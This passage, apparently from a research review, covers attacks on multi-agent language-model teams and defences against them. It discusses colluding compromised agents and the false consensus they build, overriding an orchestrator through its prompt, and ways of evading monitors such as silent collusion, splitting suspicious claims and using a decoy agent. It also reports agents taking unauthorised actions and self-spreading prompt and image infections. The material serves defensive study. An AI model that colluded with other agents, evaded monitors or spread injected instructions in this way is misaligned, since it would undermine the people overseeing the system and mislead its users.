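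A-Trust may also decline gradually partly because its filter runs outside the team, so the attacker never controls it, however large f becomes. In MaMa, the adversary can take over the agents that check other agents' work. A fairer comparison would either let the attacker compromise A-Trust's filter or give MaMa's teams an approver that the attacker can't compromise.

A team could use both approaches by filtering messages before looking for agreement. Suppose four agents in a group of ten are compromised, and the filter catches 80% of false answers and wrongly blocks 10% of honest ones. On average, fewer than one false answer and more than five honest ones would remain, which SecMAS could handle easily. But if the attackers have learned to get past the filter, all four false answers remain and the filter removes only honest ones, so the combination would be slightly weaker than SecMAS alone.

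## Coordinated attackers compared with independent ones

Three compromised agents in a team of five can win any vote by agreeing on one wrong answer. If their answers differ, they may lose to the two honest agents, as the credibility-scoring experiments suggested. Coordination matters just as much against SecMAS, the rule that adopts the answer with the closest neighbours. In the earlier example with ten agents, four identical false answers beat six honest ones. If the false answers resembled one another only as much as they resembled the honest ones, the honest answers would win even with eight compromised agents.

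The tests of filters and voting rules described so far mostly changed the number of compromised agents. To find out what coordination adds, researchers have to keep that number fixed and change how the compromised agents work together.

### Three ways to attack a debate

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on debates, in which several agents answer the same question and then criticise one another's answers. Each of five agents proposes an answer, with its reasoning and evidence, then reads the other four responses and revises its own. An orchestrator, also a language model, reads the revised responses and decides on the team's answer. It doesn't have to follow the majority.

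The main test used GPT-4o and 100 factual questions, such as which film has earned the most worldwide. The agents could search a collection of documents for each question. The attacker replaced the prompts of f agents in one of three ways:

- Colluding agents all argue for the same wrong answer.
- Independent agents each choose their own wrong answer.
- Inconsistent agents send different answers and evidence to different members of the team, like the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem.

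| Attack | f | Correct team answers turned wrong | Correct honest agents that switched | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 1 | 14.81% | 2.14% | 58% |
| Colluding | 2 | 16.98% | 0.75% | 60% |
| Colluding | 3 | 28.30% | 3.26% | 49% |
| Independent | 1 | 7.55% | 1.60% | 53% |
| Independent | 2 | 11.32% | 1.42% | 59% |
| Independent | 3 | 11.32% | 0.00% | 52% |
| Inconsistent | 3 | 5.66% | 1.06% | 74% |

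The first percentage column covers only the questions that the team answered correctly without an attack, about 53 of the 100. Three colluding agents therefore changed about 15 answers from right to wrong, while three independent agents changed six and inconsistent ones changed three.

Coordination doesn't explain the whole difference between colluding and independent attackers. A lone agent has nobody to collude with, yet at f = 1 eight answers turned wrong with the colluding prompt and only four with the independent prompt. Liu and colleagues note that the three kinds of attack also differ in their prompts, report formats and rules for delivering messages. The gap between colluding and independent agents is 7 percentage points at f = 1, 6 at f = 2 and 17 at f = 3. If the wording of the prompts accounts for about 7 points at every f, coordination added about 10 points at f = 3 and nothing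 at f = 2. This estimate is rough because there were so few questions.

The independent agents were also not fully independent, because they read one another's answers during the debate. On the film question, for which the right answer is *Avatar*, they began with *Titanic*, the *Avatar* sequel and *Avatar*. By the end, all three agents had settled on *Titanic*. A comparison with agents that never converged might show a larger benefit from collusion.

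Contradictory claims are less useful here than to the traitorous generals, because the attacker has to persuade the orchestrator to accept one wrong answer, and the orchestrator sees every agent's final response. On the film question, the inconsistent agents told one of the honest agents the right answer.

However, inconsistent agents caused the most unauthorised actions. In the fairly harmless example that Liu and colleagues describe, the orchestrator saved its answer in a file when the user had asked only for the answer. Attacks with other goals were more dangerous. When three compromised agents pushed for an unauthorised change instead of a wrong answer, the team took an unauthorised action in 96% of tasks.

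### Why honest agents rarely switched

At f = 3, collusion turned 28.30% of the team's correct answers wrong, but only 3.26% of the honest agents who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The first figure counts questions and the second counts agents. The 3.26% is probably three agents out of 92, and three switches can explain at most three of the 15 team answers that became wrong. In the other cases, the orchestrator probably went wrong without any honest agent abandoning a correct answer.

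In some of those cases, the honest agents may have been wrong from the start. Random variation between runs seems to explain little, because only one or two of the team's answers changed when three compromised agents pursued goals other than causing a wrong answer.

The film question shows how colluding agents can win without persuading the honest ones. Both honest agents first answered *Avatar*, while the three compromised agents claimed that *Avengers: Endgame* came first. The honest agents searched the documents again and found no support for *Endgame*, but they became unsure and changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". The orchestrator then had three confident reports and two uncertain ones, and it chose *Endgame*, citing the three agents' agreement.

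An attacker who creates enough doubt can remove a correct vote without gaining a false one. If the switching rate counts only definite wrong answers, it does not measure this effect.

### An orchestrator that weighs reasons

With three of five agents giving the same wrong answer, a majority vote would have failed every time. The orchestrator failed on only 28% of questions, because it could compare the agents' evidence as well as count their answers. In the independent attack on the film question, all three compromised agents gave *Titanic* as their final answer, but the orchestrator chose *Avatar* because the claims for *Titanic* relied on invented sources.

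The orchestrator made a similar judgement in a test where no agent was compromised. Liu and colleagues forged documents saying that John Clarke had won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics and planted them in the databases of three agents. Those three agents reported Clarke, while the two with clean databases reported John Clauser, the correct answer. The orchestrator chose Clauser because no reliable source supported Clarke. A single agent that read the forged documents answered Clarke.

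But forged documents were more effective overall than collusion, turning about 60% of the team's correct answers wrong, compared with 28% for three colluding agents. An adversary that controls three agents could make them send the same reports that the misled agents sent, including the forged evidence. Its best attack at f = 3 should therefore succeed on about 60% of questions or more, so the collusion tested was a fairly weak attack.

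The colluding attack succeeded less often against better models. With three compromised agents, it succeeded on 6.9% of questions when the whole team ran on GPT-5 and 3.3% when it ran on GPT-6 Astra. The orchestrator and the debating agents changed models together, so the test doesn't show which of them made the difference. Longer debates didn't help, as the attack succeeded on 27% of questions with two rounds and 33% with three.

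The power to overrule a dishonest majority also lets a compromised orchestrator overrule an honest one. Liu and colleagues added instructions to the orchestrator's prompt telling it to ignore the agents and return a chosen wrong answer. This worked on every question, even though all five debating agents were honest. If the orchestrator counts as an agent, compromising that one agent did more damage than compromising three others.

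Adding honest debaters doesn't help against a compromised orchestrator, because it ignores them too. If ordinary program code counts the votes instead, the attacker has no orchestrator prompt to rewrite, but any three compromised agents out of the five can decide the result by voting together. The better choice depends on whether the designer can protect the orchestrator more reliably than a majority of the other agents.

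### Attackers that react to one another

Attackers can do more than repeat the same answer. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (*GroupGuard*, 2026) tested three social tactics on teams of five agents, two of them compromised. In a false consensus, the attackers endorse each other's claims to make a wrong answer look widely accepted. In targeted suppression, they both attack one honest agent's credibility. In group exclusion, they support each other and reject whatever anyone else says.

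The teams answered general-knowledge, maths and programming questions. The best collusive tactic succeeded more often than the best individual attack with all three models tested, by 15 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.1, 19 with Qwen3-32B and 7 with Qwen3-235B. However, the individual attackers either spread false facts or took on disruptive personalities, so part of the difference may come from what the attackers said rather than from their cooperation.

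*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison. Its independent and cooperative attackers both argued for the same wrong answer, but only the cooperative ones knew which messages came from their allies and how to respond to them. In each round, a cooperative attacker endorsed its ally's argument if it judged the argument persuasive, and otherwise offered a new one for the same answer.

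Each team had five agents, two of them compromised, and reached its answer by majority vote after three rounds of discussion. Averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions and three models, accuracy was 35.7% against independent attackers and 30.3% against cooperative ones. Most of the difference came from GPT-5-Nano, whose accuracy dropped from 29.5% to 17.9%. Accuracy dropped only from 59.4% to 56.2% with Qwen-Plus and from 18.1% to 16.9% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-3.5 Turbo teams were already doing so badly that a better attack could not make them much worse.

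Honest agents seem to have been much easier to persuade in these teams than in the debates run by Liu and colleagues. Two attackers can't outvote three honest agents who agree, yet the attackers' chosen answer won 61% of the time when they didn't cooperate and 67% when they did. With Qwen-Plus, the undefended team also became less accurate from one round to the next. The agents had no documents to check, so they had only their own knowledge to weigh against a confident argument. The low switching rate on the factual questions may therefore depend on honest agents having good evidence.

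### Checking one sentence at a time

Luo and colleagues also built a defence called STAR (Sentence-Level Trustworthiness Analysis and Rectification). After each round, it works through every agent's message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into sentences.
2. A language model, the verifier, decides whether each sentence is true and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. For each false sentence, it also writes a correction.
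3. The program adds up the verifier's confidence in all the sentences it marked false. If the total is above 0.3, the agent becomes a suspect.
4. The other agents receive the suspect's message with the corrections included. The suspect also loses its vote on the final answer.

In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but an attacker argued for "building". In its first two sentences, the attacker correctly explained that the building needed power for the lighting and sound. In the third, it concluded that the building's need for electricity was the fundamental reason. The verifier accepted the first two sentences and marked the third false with a confidence of 0.4, just enough to make the attacker a suspect.

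Luo and colleagues compared STAR with four existing defences. Challenger & Inspector and ARGUS use reviewing agents to challenge and correct messages. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard use neural networks to look for suspicious agents in the communication graph and isolate them. The table gives average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and question set, followed by the gain over an undefended team facing the same attack.

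| Defence | Accuracy, independent attackers | Accuracy, cooperative attackers | Gain, independent | Gain, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% | – | – |
| Challenger & Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% | 12 points | 13 points |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% | 14 points | 17 points |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% | 20 points | 18 points |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% | 21 points | 29 points |
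| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% | 34 points | 39 points |

BlindGuard lost the most accuracy when attackers cooperated and was the only defence whose gain shrank. Nearly all of its loss occurred with GPT-5-Nano, where its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 67% to 45%. If BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, two attackers that echo each other may be harder to spot. G-Safeguard became more accurate against cooperating attackers, perhaps because it detects the pattern of mutual support.

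Coordination between attackers barely affected STAR, probably because STAR checks each message separately, as A-Trust does. Coordination should do much more harm to rules that count agreement. STAR also did well in a larger test where three of seven agents were compromised, with an accuracy of about 69% against independent attackers and 70% against cooperative ones.

Most of STAR's benefit came from the corrections. Against cooperative attackers, removing the corrections lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 42.5%, while letting suspected agents keep their votes lowered it only to 62.7%. This fits the evidence that the attackers did most of their damage by persuading honest agents. But the verifier sees the question, so its corrections partly answer it. Comparing the team with the verifier working alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from the discussion.

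The attackers in these tests didn't try to evade STAR. Since STAR adds up suspicion separately for each agent, a coalition could divide a misleading argument so that each member makes only one slightly doubtful claim. Two agents scoring 0.25 each would stay below the threshold, while one agent making both claims would exceed it. Each defence could also name at most three suspects per round. No test had more than three compromised agents, so the results don't show how STAR would perform against a larger number.

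### One saboteur and two colluders

Kavathekar and colleagues tested both single and colluding compromised agents in their TAMAS benchmark, and the single agents appeared far more dangerous. In teams of four built with AutoGen, a software framework for connecting agents, a single compromised agent succeeded in 40% to 50% of attempts on average. Two colluding agents succeeded in 3% to 13%, depending on how the team organised its work.

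The two attacks had different standards of success, so this result doesn't mean that collusion makes attackers weaker. The lone agent only had to produce misleading output or make the task fail, whereas both colluding agents had to use their own harmful tools. At least one of them did so in 22% to 34% of attempts on average.

The published figures also contain an error. With Llama 3.1 8B in a fixed rotation, both colluders reportedly used their tools in 34% of attempts and at least one did so in only 20%, but the second figure cannot be lower than the first.

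In TAMAS, Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an attack in which a compromised agent used only persuasive language and took no harmful action itself. It failed with every model and in every kind of team. But in the BAD-ACTS benchmark, compromised agents often persuaded honest ones to take harmful actions. The failure in TAMAS is therefore weak evidence that honest agents are hard to persuade, and may have more to do with the particular attack.

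### Signs of collusion

GroupGuard, a defence by Tao and colleagues, looks for a pattern that a lone attacker can't produce: attackers supporting one another. An auditor agent labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or giving information, and builds a graph of who supports and questions whom. It looks for small groups that endorse one another heavily and aim their criticism at dissenters. Suspects must then answer multiple-choice questions designed to reveal malicious intentions. If an agent fails, GroupGuard cuts its outgoing links so that it can no longer send messages to the team.

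GroupGuard identified agents with 83.2% accuracy against a false consensus with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 82.4% for G-Safeguard and 64.8% for AutoDefense, which analyses the text of messages. Without its test questions, GroupGuard's accuracy fell to 63.4%. Three of the five agents were honest, so if the measure counts every agent, a detector that labelled them all honest would score 60%. Mutual endorsement therefore seems to be a useful reason to investigate an agent but weak proof of guilt, because honest agents also support one another when they have found the right answer.

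Attackers can avoid leaving this pattern by saying less. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied simulated committees in which a hidden group tried to push through an option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best monitor that used only the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

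Colluders are much easier to detect once they have voted. Mohsin and Rahman measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Using the rule also requires knowing which option the colluders want, which a real defender may not know.

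Another approach is to examine the models' internal activations instead of their messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that combines signals from the whole group, though detectors trained on some situations worked only partly in others. Mohsin and Rahman tested the method on agents that had been told to collude but refused. It couldn't distinguish them from real colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A detector they trained themselves reached 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. These detectors mostly detected the instruction to collude rather than an agent's decision to do so.

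Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision itself. They gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to join. A detector trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of attempts, far more than the monitor of public positions caught, but too few for the detector to be relied on alone.

Attackers that stay silent give up the mutual support that made the cooperative attack more persuasive. This loss matters least when they already hold enough votes to win, since they no longer need to persuade anyone. A monitor that looks for mutual endorsement is therefore most useful against a small coalition that needs honest agents' votes, and least useful against one that already has a majority.

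## Agents trained against a single adversary

Detecting hostile agents matters less if honest agents are hard to mislead. Adversarial training changes the models that a team's agents run on, whereas the defences described so far change only the team's prompts, tools, communication graph or rules for handling messages. A developer attacks the team, collects the situations in which honest agents went wrong, and trains the agents to act in those situations as they would have without the attack.

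In the bill-paying team, for example, a compromised drafter might convince the approver that the electricity company has a new account number. The developer would save the conversation up to the approver's mistake, then train the approver's model to keep using the account number printed on the bill, as it did when the drafter was honest. If every attack in training comes from one compromised agent, the design number is one, but it is implicit in the training examples and isn't recorded in any setting.

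### An insider that practises on a copy of the team

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training to protect a debate against a strong attacker that they had also trained. Each team had three honest agents and one compromised agent, the insider. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, for three rounds. Only the honest agents' final answers counted in the majority vote, so the insider could win only by persuading them.

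The insider ran on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the Qwen3.5-9B that the honest agents used. Ju and colleagues trained it in stages:

1. They trained another small model to imitate the honest agents, using about 3,000 recorded debates. This "world model" reads what an honest agent has read and predicts its next message and answer.
2. The insider wrote several arguments for a chosen wrong answer. The world model predicted how the honest agents would react to each, and the insider learned to prefer the more effective ones.
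3. The insider practised whole debates against the world model, earning a reward of 1 if the majority chose the target answer and −1 if it chose the correct one.
4. The insider then debated the real honest agents, and learned to write the kind of argument that the world model ranked highest in those debates.

In the final tests, the insider wrote eight arguments each turn and sent the one the world model rated most persuasive. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack, a persuader that other researchers had trained on single listeners, reduced it only to 42.8%.

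One question was to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. The insider wrote out the addition, gave 12 as the result and announced a "final consensus" on that answer. An honest agent that had correctly answered 10 then praised the insider's calculation and switched to 12.

One of the three honest agents was prompted to be extremely suggestible, which made the team easier to mislead. But if the agents were equally accurate to begin with and the insider had misled only the suggestible one, accuracy would have stayed at about 46%. The other two must often have been misled as well.

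The insider was also hard to spot. A monitor that read the finished debates identified it in 13% of them. The same monitor flagged one of the agents in 20.5% of debates without an attack.

### Three filters against the trained insider

Ju and colleagues first tried three existing defences that control which messages an honest agent reads. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy with each defence and with adversarial training.

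| Defence | No attack | One insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

W-MSR recovered about half of the lost accuracy, SAC about a quarter and CP-WBFT about a sixth. The insider had no chance to adapt to these defences, so a new search for attacks could lower the figures.

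In the original CP-WBFT method, as Ju and colleagues describe it, agents with low confidence first adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. An aggregator then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. This average does not depend on the number of supporters, so one compromised agent with a confidence of 0.99 would beat three honest agents at 0.90. A coalition would therefore gain little from a second member.

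Ju and colleagues tested only the first step, in a stricter form. They calculated confidence from the probability that an agent's model gave to its chosen answer, so the insider couldn't just claim to be certain. Each honest agent then ignored any neighbour less confident than itself. The defence performed poorly, even though the insider had to argue for an assigned answer to which its own model often gave a low probability. One possible reason is that an honest agent that is unsure of its own answer accepts messages from neighbours that aren't very confident either. Once the insider has misled one agent, that agent may also repeat the wrong answer with high calculated confidence.

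The version of W-MSR in this test is the one most likely to perform worse with a second insider. Answers to multiple-choice questions have no largest or smallest value, so each honest agent instead ignored the one dissenting neighbour whose answer had the least support. A lone insider is often that neighbour. With two insiders and two honest agents, an honest agent that has picked an answer nobody else supports hears the correct answer once and the insiders' answer twice, so it discards the correct one.

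### Training honest agents to keep their answers

For adversarial training, Ju and colleagues ran an earlier version of the insider against the honest agents and saved what each agent read before every reply. They then compared debates on the same question with and without the attack. They called a reply under attack "consistent" if it matched the agent's answer at that point in the attack-free debate, and "swayed" if it did not.

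The honest agents' model wrote at least four replies to each saved situation. When some replies were consistent and others swayed, Ju and colleagues paired one of each. They trained the model on 5,652 such pairs to make the consistent reply more likely. Because the model had written both replies, the training only reinforced responses it could already produce.

Developers can use this method with questions that have no answer key. If an agent would have been wrong without the attack, the training rewards it for staying wrong. The training is meant only to undo the damage from an attack, not to make the agents better at the task.

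The trained agents were 68.8% accurate against the final insider, 2.5 percentage points below their accuracy without an attack. They were 68.1% accurate against the strongest earlier attack, which had reduced the untrained agents' accuracy to 42.8%. Other researchers had trained that attacker separately, so the honest agents had learned more than how to recognise one insider's phrases.

### What would happen with a second insider

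Ju and colleagues didn't test the trained agents against several insiders or against an insider retrained to beat them, and they list both as limitations. Because the insider wasn't retrained, 68.8% is only an upper limit on the team's accuracy under the best attack by a single insider (f = 1).

Honest agents that succeed against one insider might have learned any of several habits. The table compares three of these habits in a team with two insiders who back the same wrong answer.

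| What the honest agent learned | One insider | Two insiders | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an argument before accepting it | Resists errors it can detect | Resists the same errors | Extra effort |
| Ignore an answer that only one other agent supports | Resists | May follow the insiders | Ignores a lone agent that is right |
| Never change an answer | Resists | Resists | Loses the benefit of discussion |

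An agent that has learned to check answers should still catch errors when it faces several adversaries, because the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 10 however many agents claim it is 12. Learning to resist confident language or false announcements of consensus should also help when two agents use these tactics. But an agent that has learned to trust any answer with two supporters relies on there being only one compromised agent, and two can exploit this by supporting the same wrong answer.

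If the trained agents never changed their answers, adversaries could not persuade them, and the team's accuracy would be almost independent of f. But the team would do no better than a vote among agents that never speak to each other. Comparing the agents' accuracy before and after discussion would help rule this out, as would testing whether an agent with a wrong answer changes its mind when given a correct argument against it.

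The training examples give some reason to hope that the defence will transfer to teams with several adversaries. Ju and colleagues collected them from teams without a defence, where agents misled by the insider repeated its answer to the others. In later rounds, an honest agent probably often received two or three messages supporting the same wrong answer, so it had some practice at resisting a hostile majority even though only one agent was compromised (f = 1).

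However, a misled agent helps the first insider less than a second insider would, because it believes what it says and may change its mind again. A second insider could present a different false derivation of the same answer, pretend to have checked the first insider's work, or attack the one remaining agent that disagrees. The training examples would include these tactics only if a misled agent happened to produce them.

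Ju and colleagues tested larger teams, but only by adding honest agents. In a separate game, agents moved along a line from 0 to 20 and tried to meet at the same position. With four to eight honest agents and no defence, a single insider lowered the chance of meeting within 20 rounds by 24 to 33 percentage points. The insider's share of the team fell from 20% to 11% as the team grew, but the damage did not steadily decline, so adding honest agents doesn't necessarily reduce an insider's influence. The experiment did not test a second insider, which could coordinate with the first.

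A second insider could also reach agents that the first cannot. In the same game, Ju and colleagues arranged six agents in a star, with one in the centre connected to all the others. An insider in the centre cut the agreement rate from 24% to 2%. An insider on the edge did no harm when a stubborn honest agent was in the centre.

Retraining the insider may matter as much as adding another. Its world model learned to imitate the honest agents before they were hardened, so it may predict the hardened agents poorly. The insider got most of its strength from training. An untrained insider that used the same world model to choose its arguments lowered accuracy only to 55.2%. To retrain the insider, a tester would record debates with the hardened agents and repeat each stage. This is realistic, since the original attack needed about 3,000 recorded debates and another 3,000 live ones. A tester should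 run the experiment with one insider before two, to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the second insider.

### Training a model to design teams

A developer can also train the model that designs a team instead of the models that work in it. MaMa searches for better designs without training its designer, but *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to write each design as a sequence of symbols. Some symbols stand for actions, such as reasoning, filtering or reaching agreement, and others connect agents in a chain or in parallel. A compiler turns the sequence into a working team, which attempts the task while a monitor checks for failures.

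The network learns from a reward:

R = αu + ρr_ext + ηr_int − βc

Here u is 1 if the team's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of running the team. The score r_ext measures how well the team resisted outside attacks, and r_int measures how well it avoided failures of its own. The other symbols are fixed weights. Each time an attack gets past a safeguard, r_ext is multiplied by a constant less than 1. If the constant is 0.8, one violation gives a score of 0.8 and three give about 0.51.

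Training makes the network produce each design with a probability proportional to its reward, so it can keep several designs that work equally well. The monitor also writes comments on what went wrong, and the system uses them to improve the agents' prompts and later designs.

Yue and colleagues compared AutoRAS with 11 other methods on four sets of tasks. They report that it performed best both with and without attacks, and that attacks reduced its performance the least.

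These results don't show that the defence transfers to teams with more compromised agents. The reward depends on the number of violations, not on how many agents caused them. One compromised agent might cause three violations, while three that cooperate might cause a single, more serious one. A team could also withstand much stronger attack prompts than it met in training and still fail when two agents are compromised (f = 2). A stronger prompt makes one agent more persuasive but leaves the filtering agent honest, whereas a second compromised agent could be the filter itself.

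A test of transfer would also require freezing AutoRAS carefully. The network takes reports of earlier failures as input before it designs a team. If those reports include attacks by two agents, the network can redesign the team in response even though its weights haven't changed. The test would then come closer to measuring S(2, 2) than S(1, 2).

### Working out which teammate is hostile

Researchers have studied similar problems in teams that don't use language. In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward, such as for winning a video game battle. A hostile teammate can mislead the others by how it acts. In one StarCraft battle, a compromised soldier advanced as if to help. Two wounded teammates retreated, relying on it for cover, and the enemy killed a third.

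*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents EIR-MAPPO, a method that gives each agent a neural network to estimate which teammates are hostile, based on what the agent has seen so far. The agent can then cooperate with teammates it trusts and protect itself from the others. The hostile agent also learns during training, so the honest agents face an opponent that keeps improving.

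Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in a food-gathering game, a simple game of matching choices, and StarCraft. They froze each trained team, then trained a new attacker for every position. The method did about as well as a version in which the agents knew from the start who was hostile.

All of this assumed at most one attacker in each game. Li and colleagues describe the extension to several attackers as straightforward. That may be true for a developer who trains a new team against two attackers, but a team trained against one could draw the wrong conclusions when it faces two.

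Suppose an honest agent has two teammates, B and C, and considers three possibilities equally likely: B is hostile, C is hostile, or neither is. It then sees B do something 20 times as likely from a hostile agent as from an honest one, and C do something 10 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is hostile rises from 33% to 65% (20/31), while the probability that C is hostile slips from 33% to 32%. C's probability doesn't rise because the agent assumes that at most one teammate is hostile, so it treats the evidence against B as a reason to trust C.

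If the agent instead starts with the same one-third probability that each teammate is hostile, but allows that both may be, the probabilities rise to 91% for B and 83% for C. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference in how the agent judges C comes entirely from the assumption of a single attacker.

Two compromised agents, B and C, could exploit this by using B as a decoy. B would behave so badly that everyone identified it, which would give C more freedom to cause harm. An attacker with only one agent can't use this strategy, so training at f = 1 gives honest agents no reason to prepare for it.

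Li and colleagues prove that their agents' beliefs eventually converge on the truth, but only if every possibility starts with a probability above zero. A belief that gives two attackers zero probability doesn't meet this condition when there are two. Their neural network only approximates Bayes' rule, so it might still flag both, but it would not have been trained to do so.

Li and colleagues argue that training agents to suspect everyone makes them too cautious, since an adversary is unlikely to control all of them. This training looks like the safest alternative because an agent that never relies on its teammates can't be betrayed, but such an agent also can't carry out plans that need two agents.

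### Tests that change the number of attackers

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) come close to training against one attacker and testing against several in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attackers are bystanders that influence other agents through a shared environment, such as a battlefield or a motorway. In a StarCraft battle with one soldier on each side, this attack cut the victim's win rate from 100% to 4%.

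PATROL, a defence based on adversarial training, raised the victim's win rate under attack to 82%. Peng and colleagues explain that PATROL suits a contest between one victim and one attacker the defender already knows about. When they retrained the attackers "under modified adversarial density", presumably meaning with a different number of them, the victim's win rate fell to 38%.

The fall of 44 percentage points shows that the protection was fragile, but the cause is unclear because Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them in the same step. Their description doesn't give the new number of attackers. Retraining a single attacker would show how much of the fall comes from adaptation alone. The attackers weren't members of the victim's team, so they couldn't exploit trust between teammates.

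Peng and colleagues found that attacks generally became more effective as they added attackers. In their tests, simple retraining against three attackers with fixed behaviour raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The debaters in *Persuasion from Within* showed no such drop, perhaps because their training only selected between replies that the model already gave. Anyone who trains agents against larger coalitions should also measure how they perform without an attack.

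In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment comparing disturbances to one agent with disturbances to the whole team. They ran 82,620 tests on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, disturbing what the agents observed or how they acted. They concluded that a policy's robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't predict its robustness to the other.

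This is a good reason not to rank defences for f = 3 by their scores at f = 1, but it isn't a test of transfer, because the agents were trained normally, without attacks, and had no defence to transfer. The disturbances also differed in strength, with a setting of 0.2 when one agent was disturbed and 0.1 for each agent when all were. For actions, a setting of 0.2 means that the agent follows the disturbed behaviour only a fifth of the time, which is far from full control. The published statistical test shows that the correlations differ with the number of disturbed agents, which is weaker than showing that there is no correlation.

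Li, Mao and colleagues also point to the opposite failure in an earlier method, M3DDPG, which trained agents to cope when all their teammates behaved slightly badly. Those agents did poorly when a single teammate behaved very badly.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by varying the number of fully compromised agents during training. Some debates would have none, some would have one, and others would have two or three working together. The honest agents would then learn that support from a second agent is useful evidence but not proof. However, agents that meet coalitions too often in training may learn to ignore honest agreement as well. How often to include coalitions depends partly on how easily an attacker who controls one agent can gain control of another.

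## How one compromised agent can become several

Designing a team to withstand one compromised agent makes sense if compromises are rare and one doesn't make another more likely. The second condition often fails. A compromised agent can pass the attacker's instructions to its teammates, and agents that run on the same model can all fall for the same attack. Agents sometimes start working together against their operator's wishes with no attacker involved. An attack can realistically start with one compromised agent, but a defence also has to keep more agents from being compromised.

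### Instructions that spread between agents

Early demonstrations used prompts containing instructions to copy them. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, and gave one agent such a prompt. It reached every agent in the smallest town after about five turns and in the largest after about eleven. The prompt spread this well only if it also tricked agents into rating it as an important memory. Otherwise, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

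An agent that obeys a single poisoned message still counts as honest. But if the message stays in the agent's memory, affects its later conversations and makes it pass the message on, the attacker in practice controls the agent, and it makes sense to count it towards f.

Images can spread in the same way. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, simulated 128 agents that each kept an album of ten images. In every round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair wrote a short plan, retrieved the image from its album that best fitted the plan, and asked its partner about the image. The partner answered and added the image to its own album. The attacker's image contained small changes that made agents retrieve it for almost any plan and then produce harmful text.

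The infected share of the agents, p, changes from one round to the next as follows:

new p = p + ½βp(1 − p) − γp

Here β is the probability that an infected agent, when it asks the question, infects a healthy partner, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The factor of ½ appears because each agent asks the question only half the time. A small infection grows if β is more than twice γ.

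If infection is certain and no agent recovers, p, the share of agents infected, at first grows by about half each round. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker with access to a single agent, but their simulations start with four infected agents by default. With that start, the formula predicts that 51% of agents will be infected after eight rounds, and the simulations measured between 47% and 55% in undefended teams. Starting with one infected agent would delay the spread by only three or four rounds. A defence that can handle one hostile agent but not two might therefore fail almost immediately.

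### Looking for an infection before it spreads

Ma and colleagues' defence, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), makes each agent privately simulate its next conversations. The agent plays several characters with different personalities, who make plans, retrieve images and talk about them. In a healthy agent, the characters choose different images and have different conversations, while in an infected one they keep choosing the attacker's image and giving similar replies. FLP treats an agent as infected if the variety of its images and the variety of its conversations both fall below thresholds taken from healthy teams.

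FLP then tries to remove the image. If the rehearsed conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the infection is probably recent, so FLP deletes the newest image and the latest chat record. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half the same way, and keeps dividing any half that looks infected. When a suspicious group has three images or fewer, FLP deletes them all.

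Without a defence, every agent was infected at some point within 24 rounds. With FLP, at most seven of the 128 agents (5.5%) became infected at any point in 64 rounds. If those seven include the four that were infected at the start, only three others caught the infection. In five of the eight attack settings, no agent became infected, because FLP had removed the image before the first conversation.

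Ma and colleagues also increased the number of agents infected at the start from four to 32, a quarter of the team. The infection rate rose briefly, then returned to zero within two or three rounds. Like the message filters tested earlier, FLP doesn't rely on an honest majority, because each agent checks only its own album.

The check wrongly flagged about 6% or 7% of healthy agents in a separate test, and the clean-up kept only 81% of harmless images. Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the agents in the detection test were infected, but the precision and accuracy they report are consistent with a test in which 30% were.

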